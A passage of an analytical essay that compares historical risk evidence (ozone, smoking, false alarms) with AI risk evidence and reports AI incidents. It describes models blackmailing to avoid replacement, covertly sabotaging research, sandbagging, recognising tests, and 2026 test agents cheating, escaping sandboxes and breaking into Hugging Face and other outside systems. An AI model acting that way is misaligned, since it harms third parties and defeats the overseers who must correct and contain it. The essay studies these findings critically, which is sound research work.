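The American political scientist John Kingdon argued that such moments matter because a major policy change usually requires three things at once. Officials must see a condition as a problem, someone must have a workable solution ready, and the politics must be favourable, for instance because the public mood has shifted or new leaders have taken office. When all three coincide, a *policy window* opens, often briefly, and people who have been promoting a solution, whom Kingdon calls *policy entrepreneurs*, have a chance to get it adopted.

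The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill fits this pattern. The tanker spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. According to AI Impacts, Congress passed a law the next year that phased in double hulls, which make a tanker less likely to leak when it hits something.

A measurement most obviously helps establish that there is a problem, but it can also contribute to the other two conditions. The blood survey, for instance, helped the EPA choose and defend a strict limit on lead. The Ozone Trends Panel changed the politics by helping to persuade DuPont, which had opposed deep cuts in CFCs, to give them up.

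Kingdon's account is hard to test because, whenever a law passes, someone can say the three conditions must have coincided. It is more useful as a list of things that may be missing.

### From a crisis to a treaty

Writers on AI governance have applied Kingdon's account to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and COVID-19, to find out when a crisis leads to an international agreement. They propose five conditions:

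- an existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests point the same way
- a solution that is ready to use

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area. American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and other countries reviewed their training and emergency plans. No treaty followed. The accident had not harmed other countries, and the United States could fix the faults by changing its own rules.

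Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe in 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had admitted to an accident. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft these quickly because it already had the experts and the Soviet Union was a member. But the conventions dealt with what happens after an accident and did not make any reactor safer. Nuclear operators did more about prevention by forming a worldwide association modelled partly on the American institute.

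The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency existed at the time of both accidents, and the cause at Fukushima was clear, but this time governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. This may be because less harm had crossed borders.

COVID-19 harmed every country, and the World Health Organization had existed for decades, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and before finishing the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Rich countries had made cooperation harder by putting their own citizens first in the competition for vaccines, as had the argument over whether the virus came from a laboratory.

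The ozone case meets the five conditions less fully than is usually supposed. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole, and CFC substitutes for many uses were still years away. The conditions probably make agreement easier, but four main cases are too few to show which of the five are essential.

### When kinds of evidence disagree

Agreement between studies is more convincing when the studies have different weaknesses than when they share one. The case against smoking rested on hospital studies, cohort studies, experiments that produced tumours in mice, and the long rise in lung cancer deaths. Patients' faulty memories could have distorted the hospital studies but not the mouse experiments.

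When two kinds of evidence seem to conflict, it helps to ask whether each could have detected the harm. In the early 1980s, chemists predicted an ozone loss that field measurements did not show. The two were consistent, because the predicted loss was too small to detect so soon. Officials could fairly say the loss was unconfirmed, but not that it had been refuted. The prediction justified a first limit on CFCs, but it was a poor guide to how strict that limit should be because it did not anticipate the ozone hole.

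Tar readings from the smoking machine had fallen, yet the American Cancer Society found a higher risk of lung cancer among smokers in its later group than in its earlier one. The readings were only a proxy for harm, so good evidence about the harm itself should have outweighed them. But regulators could not have applied this rule automatically, because the early studies of disease had seemed to support the readings.

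A proxy can also exaggerate danger. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not appear to operate in humans. The tumours that cigarette tar caused in mice might have been misleading in the same way, but by then researchers also had evidence from people.

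### False alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner accept four cases as unnecessary regulation, including saccharin. They wrote the review for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume to fill a gap in the 2001 volume, whose editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

The review counts a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged examples, most of them from a few critics of regulation. They checked each example against reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise against national reviews or journal articles.

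| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which critics had dismissed as false alarms but later evidence strongly confirmed. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution when there are grounds for it.

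Their count supports a weaker conclusion. Four of 88 is about 5%, but the 88 include 11 cases without any regulation and 32 without a verdict. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the uncertain cases proved harmless and the other half proved to be real risks, there would be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks. None of these figures measures how often precaution goes wrong, because the sample contains only rules that somebody had complained about.

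The definition also excludes some harmful mistakes. Fear of the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine led British parents to avoid it, but the episode does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that an earlier version of this analysis used questionable criteria that labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Some of the verdicts are open to that objection. For example, the list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators still allow. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

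Acting on a false alarm can still have been sensible. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for enough vaccine for the whole country. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could have prevented all the financial loss from another pandemic of that size, the spending was justified at any probability of such a pandemic above about 3.5%. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the threshold would have been about 7%.

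The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases and six deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease possibly linked to the vaccine. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee barely discussed this. Waiting had a drawback, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine reached patients. But there was a sign that the virus was mild before the vaccinations began, when British researchers gave it to six volunteers and four developed only minor symptoms.

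Besides pointing to false alarms, critics of precaution object more broadly that precautions can create new risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule against taking risks forbids every option, because regulation can also be dangerous. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collect cases in which efforts to reduce one risk created others. The main histories also contain examples. MTBE replaced lead in gasoline and then leaked into water, and HFCs replaced CFCs and warmed the climate.

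Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reply that such trade-offs are a reason to decide carefully, not to give up precaution. American regulators faced such a trade-off with nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form carcinogens. In 1978 they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites in bacon. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of these carcinogens.

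That compromise required a way to reduce one risk without increasing the other. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, went less well. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animal studies suggested harm, and did not approve irradiation of spices until 1983. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The correction took about 15 years, although Hansen and Tickner say regulators can quickly correct unnecessary rules. Nobody has a complete estimate of the harm caused by the delay.

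## AI: staged demonstrations and capability tests

Animal studies misled regulators about saccharin but were right about cigarette tar. AI risk researchers have a similar problem, because most of their evidence also comes from artificial conditions. In staged demonstrations, they put a model in an invented situation to see whether it does something harmful. In *capability evaluations*, they test what a model can do, and often compare the result with a danger threshold set in advance.

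### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with researchers from several other institutions to test 16 models from different developers. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the main scenario. Each model could read and send email at a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook and was about to replace the model, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. It also learned that the decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

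All 16 models threatened to expose the affair in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if another AI model judged it to be an attempt and a software check found threatening words and the right email address. In control runs without the threats to the model and its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

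*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a more extreme version in which the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most models took actions that led to his death. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and said that in the experiments generally it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm.

The forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, as saying that the team went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The team kept a scenario because it produced blackmail, so the 96% does not estimate how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in general. Lynch was shocked that prompts developed on Claude also worked on other companies' models. Those results are more informative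 because they suggest that the fault was not specific to one company's training.

Like Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculation, the experiments show that something harmful can happen but not how often it does. Molina and Rowland, however, knew roughly how much CFC gas industry had released, so they could estimate the damage. Nobody knows how often an AI model in real use is about to be replaced and has access to a secret about the person responsible for replacing it. In that respect, the experiments are closer to Stolarski and Cicerone's 1973 finding that chlorine would destroy ozone, which came when scientists knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere.

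A vivid result can still influence people who would ignore a calculation. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The satellite pictures of the ozone hole also made an unfamiliar danger easy to grasp. But those pictures showed something that was already happening, and a reader who hears only the 96% figure may think that AI models were already blackmailing people outside the test.

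### What would count as field confirmation

To confirm the result in the field, investigators would search records of ordinary use for threats made in situations that nobody had designed to produce them. A single case would show that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. To estimate a rate, they would also need to know how many similar uses involved no threat, just as airlines include uneventful flights when they monitor flight data.

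Researchers would then have to find the cause. Lynch says that a conflict between the model's goal and the developers' was enough to produce misbehaviour in the experiments, and so was a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy. If the same mechanism operates in real use, models should make threats more often where one of these conditions is present. Instruments flown into the ozone hole provided this kind of evidence by detecting chlorine monoxide in the air that was losing ozone.

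The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use in 2025. The DeepLearning.AI summary takes this as a sign that existing training restrains models under normal conditions. That may be right, but exposure was also low, because few companies had given a model both sensitive information and the freedom to act on it. Exposure was similarly low when doctors examined drivers in two cities where leaded gasoline was still rare. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions one unplanned event since then, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its work.

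### The comparison with talking apes

*Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They take the risk seriously but argue that the evidence for scheming in current models is too weak to support strong claims either way.

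A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers and others collected such stories without working out how often a sensible combination would appear by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded exchanges between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and contained only requests for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

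Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. People often repeat the story that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. They seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

Critics also say that many studies lack proper controls. In one well-known paper, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The paper presents this as evidence that models can hide their abilities from evaluators, but one would also expect it from a model that follows instructions.

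A third charge is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so much of the impression that a model is scheming can come from an alarming cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. Yet some reports of models resisting shutdown also rest on contradictory instructions.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires. They compare a model to an actor whose performance as a gangster does not show how he behaves at home. They make the same point about the blackmail study. Its scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put heavy pressure on the model, so the result is weak evidence of what the model would do in a less contrived situation.

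This objection resembles Fisher's objection to the smoking studies, since both offer another explanation for a striking result. It is stronger in one way, because Fisher's explanation relied on an inherited trait that nobody had found, while AI models are well known to follow instructions, play roles and make mistakes.

Unlike Doll and Hill, AI researchers can run the same case again with one thing changed. When the blackmail team removed the threats to the models, the blackmail almost disappeared, so the models were not blackmailing at random. This control does not rule out role-play, because the threats also made the emails read like a thriller.

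Anthropic's later work gives the role-play explanation some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. But a model that had access to a real email account would still send a real threat if it were playing a villain. The role-play explanation matters more for fixing the fault and guessing which real situations would trigger it than for deciding whether the hazard exists.

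*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends artificial tests more directly. It proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards independent action. Researchers could then compare their own prompts with those that businesses use, which would help show how laboratory results relate to real use.

The 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues also meets some of the criticisms. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, published the transcripts, and asked whether a model had made an ordinary mistake or had recognised a conflict and acted against its instructions. In one scenario, a fictional AI laboratory went ahead with an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and openly overrode its instructions in eight more. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly interfered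 once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, though all of them sometimes intervened openly.

Small differences between runs led to very different behavior. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped an invented company founder mislead his investors in one run and refused in another. In a third run, it first helped him and then warned the investors, against his wishes.

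Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were working with, so a model may have scored low only because it wasn't tested on a version that would have made it fail. Their figures provide more than anecdotal evidence, but they do not show how common these failures are in real use.

### Faults that researchers plant

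In AI research, a *model organism* is a model deliberately trained to have a fault so that others can study it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know what the fault was then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a larger collection of such models. In a separate exercise by Taylor and colleagues, investigators without access to the models' internals failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

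These models have the same purpose as the factory workers in the 1925 lead study, whom the doctors included to check that their tests could detect fairly mild effects. *AuditBench* applies the same reasoning to AI. A model that readily confesses its fault is very easy to catch, so it is a poor substitute for one that hides it.

A planted fault may still differ from one that arises by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. Animal experiments have the same weakness, as regulators found with saccharin. Catching a planted fault shows that a method can work, but not that it would catch natural faults equally often.

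### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers use capability evaluations in deciding whether to release a model. Setting a danger threshold in advance has the advantage that someone decides how much evidence is enough before seeing the result. An American law of 1977 did this by letting regulators restrict a substance once they could reasonably expect it to damage the stratosphere. The argument over smoking lacked this advantage because the tobacco companies never said what result would convince them.

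When a model performs a dangerous task, the test shows that it has the ability. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers haven't found the right way to prompt it, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

What a model can do in a test also differs from what it helps a person to do. By 2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and many people worried that they would help novices make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

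They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

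Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

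Other measurements leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

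The written tests were a proxy for how much the models would help novices, and they probably overstated it, at least for these models and users. The trial corrected this by observing people at work, much as cotinine tests corrected the readings from smoking machines. But like the lead study of 1925, the trial came early and could give false comfort, because later models may help novices more. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill at using them will change.

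Choosing a threshold is also hard. The researchers note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice is enough to matter. Even if the figure of 1.4 were reliable, it would describe the hazard better than the harm, which also depends on how many people try to make a dangerous virus and can get the materials. The trial could not measure those things because it supplied a working laboratory.

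### Tests that a model can recognise

*Evaluation awareness* is when a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests.

Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

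These scores may overstate what happens in practice, because the researchers asked the question outright and a model might not consider it unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues made a sharper objection to an earlier study of this kind. A model that can label someone else's transcript as a test may not apply that label to its own situation, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes cannot detect whether its own computer is indoors.

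Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test need not make a model look safer, since a model might behave badly because it has detected that a simulation has no real consequences. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these numbers are too small to show a clear effect in either direction.

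One worry is that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of real uses for tests, and causes harm in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and never in the others. Harm will then occur in 0.1% of tests and 0.9% of real uses, so users will encounter it nine times as often as evaluators.

The smoking machine had a similar fault, and its error was largest for the brands that looked safest. With AI, the error could be largest for the newest models, since they are better at distinguishing tests from real use. People drew more smoke from a light cigarette than the machine did, so it eventually became clear that the machine's readings were too low. AI test results are harder to correct because evaluators do not know whether evaluation awareness makes a given model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

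Measuring awareness is also difficult. Li and colleagues found that their scores depended partly on which company's model had produced the real-use records, because all the judges tended to rate Claude's work as less test-like. They recommend publishing awareness scores next to safety results to show readers how recognisable each test was. That caveat would be useful, but people trusted the smoking machine's numbers despite the FTC's caveat. Checking what models do in real use would be the equivalent of a cotinine test.

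### Clean tests and millions of uses

Even a test that no model could recognise would leave room for rare harms. Suppose that a model passes *n* independent tests without causing harm, and people then use it *U* times. By the rule of three, the highest rate of harm compatible with the tests is about 3/*n*, so the number of harmful uses could be as high as

3*U*/*n*

A model that passes 10,000 tests and is then used 10 million times could still cause harm about 3,000 times. To bring that figure down to one, the model would have to pass three tests for every real use. No developer could run that many tests on a popular product before release, but people would accept a few thousand failures if each were trivial.

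Staged demonstrations involve far fewer runs. A model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs of the sabotage scenario could still do so in up to about 14% of such runs. (This figure comes from the exact formula because 20 runs are too few for the shortcut.) Pooling the 200 clean runs from ten models lowers the bound to 1.5%, but only if all ten interfere at the same rate, and there is no reason to assume they do.

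### Results that expire

CFCs did not change between 1974 and 1987, so evidence about them stayed valid while governments argued, but an AI model may be out of date within months. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the biology trial was still running, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. In the earlier cases, the quickest national ban came four years after the first warning. If AI rules took that long, the models that prompted them would probably be out of use by then.

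Evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous loses value quickly, because its successors are usually more capable. If a model can do it, later models probably can too, unless their developers remove the ability or block access to it. Findings about misbehaviour are the hardest to apply to later models, since new training can remove a fault or introduce one.

Researchers can repeat a test on each new model, as the scientists at Halley Bay repeated their ozone readings every year. But unlike an ozone reading, an AI test can become less reliable once it is published, because later models may learn about it in training. To avoid this problem, Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on models whose initial training was complete before the blackmail report appeared.

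The cause of a behaviour found in one model can also be present in later models. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail or had simply failed to cover such situations. They concluded that the behaviour was mainly due to the lack of coverage. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. This finding could help a developer whose models have never been given the blackmail scenario.

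### Testing a fix

The short life of AI models also has an advantage, because researchers can reproduce a fault, retrain the model and run the test again. Atmospheric scientists could not do this with the ozone hole to try out cures. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring the average rate of misbehaviour in three staged tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

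| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI avoids doing harm | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last method used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the one above it, and the text looked much less like the tests. The method also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn to pass the test and little else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

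Tobacco companies did something similar when they put holes in cigarette filters, which lowered the tar readings more than the tar that smokers inhaled. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes a fault harder to detect without removing much of it. To guard against this, they judge each fix by tests that differ from the training. The FTC had no such independent check when it adopted the smoking machine.

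Anthropic has used the broader methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which came out about six months after Opus 4 and scored zero on the blackmail tests. It says it changed its training in response to faults it had found in Opus 4, so in this case measurement probably did lead to a fix. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the same company could find and correct the fault, and the correction took fairly few resources. The results also come from the company that sells the model, and its researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

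AI systems may speed up this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI systems devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the systems had not been trying to score well on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the humans had to produce their methods in a single attempt, and the study compared these with the best automated ones.

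Researchers could already measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research involves vaguer tasks, where it is hard to tell good work from bad. AI systems could make mistakes on these tasks that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and developers might then release a misaligned model believing they had fixed it.

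## AI: real incidents and reporting schemes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The test measured how well OpenAI's models could attack software, and some of the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. Nobody had designed the situation to provoke the break-in, whereas critics of the blackmail experiments could fairly say that researchers had built the situation to get the result.

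### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

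Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag suspicious activity until 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its link to the intrusion after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI identified the link on 20 July and told the public the next day.

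Finding out why the agents did it took another five weeks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

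METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published their own report the same day. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and counted about 1,200 agents involved between 7 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only that week. The NTSB, by comparison, spent a year on the Potomac collision and decided for itself what to investigate.

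The attack shows that AI agents can harm outsiders without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had instructed the models to behave like hackers and says that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objects that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame from the people who ran the experiment. He has a point, since a better sandbox would have contained the agents, but the sandbox did not cause them to look for a way out.

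Unlike the older measurements in this history, the test also exposed outsiders to the hazard it was measuring. Spectrophotometers, for example, measured the ozone layer without damaging it. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with fewer safeguards, so testing a model may be more dangerous than any other use of it.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using the board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

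The agents' activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of it, and they closed the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board, although the June responders had seen it.

After its near miss at Dulles in 1974, United only reminded pilots to check their charts. OpenAI did more, but like United it fixed the particular fault without understanding its cause. OpenAI also had less excuse, because it could have stopped its own test at any time, while United could not change the controllers' rules.

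An outside reporting scheme might not have helped. If a law had required OpenAI to report the June alert within 72 hours, the report would have arrived by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline, it could have arrived as late as 12 July, when the attack was under way. Even the earlier report would have been useful only if someone had understood it quickly and been able to halt the test.

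### Remedies, pauses and promises

OpenAI responded to the attack in several ways, and press accounts often ran them together. Only some of them reduced the harm itself.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Closed the known routes out of the sandbox | Partial remedy; agents found another route by 8 July |
| After 20 July | Locked away the internal model most responsible | Remedy for that model |
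| August | Halted some training for two weeks | Pause |
| 26 August | Published a plan for stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Part remedy, part promise |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Halted training of its most capable models after another escape | Pause, during which it fixed flaws |
| Late September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Postponement |
| 1 October | Resumed training with internet access blocked | Remedy, if the block holds |

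OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also slowed down because early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, so the August measures had not been enough.

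A pause removes the danger only while it lasts, but it can give engineers time to work on a fix. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes a pause in September, which OpenAI used to have teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training. It also says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

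Outsiders have not confirmed that the fixes work. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

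Blocking internet access reduces exposure, because agents that cannot reach other companies cannot attack them, but it does not make the agents less inclined to cheat. The alignment training in OpenAI's plan is supposed to do that, though so far most of it has only been promised. Shelving the release, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September, kept the public from a model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests. The fault also remains in that model until somebody retrains it.

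### Other disclosures

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April, so the public learned of some of these events about three months after they happened.

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted the form there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed this in late September and told the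 police in early October.

The police complained about the delay, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Hugging Face, by contrast, had security staff who caught the intrusion within days. A government office that receives an odd form or a false tip may have no reason to suspect an AI model, so it has to rely on the developer to notice.

By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about unauthorised activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A month later the figure was over 100. Much of the increase came from a review of past activity, so it does not by itself show a rise in incidents. As with aviation reports, the count depends on how many events occur and what share of them somebody finds, and OpenAI had started searching much harder.

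### Reporting duties in law

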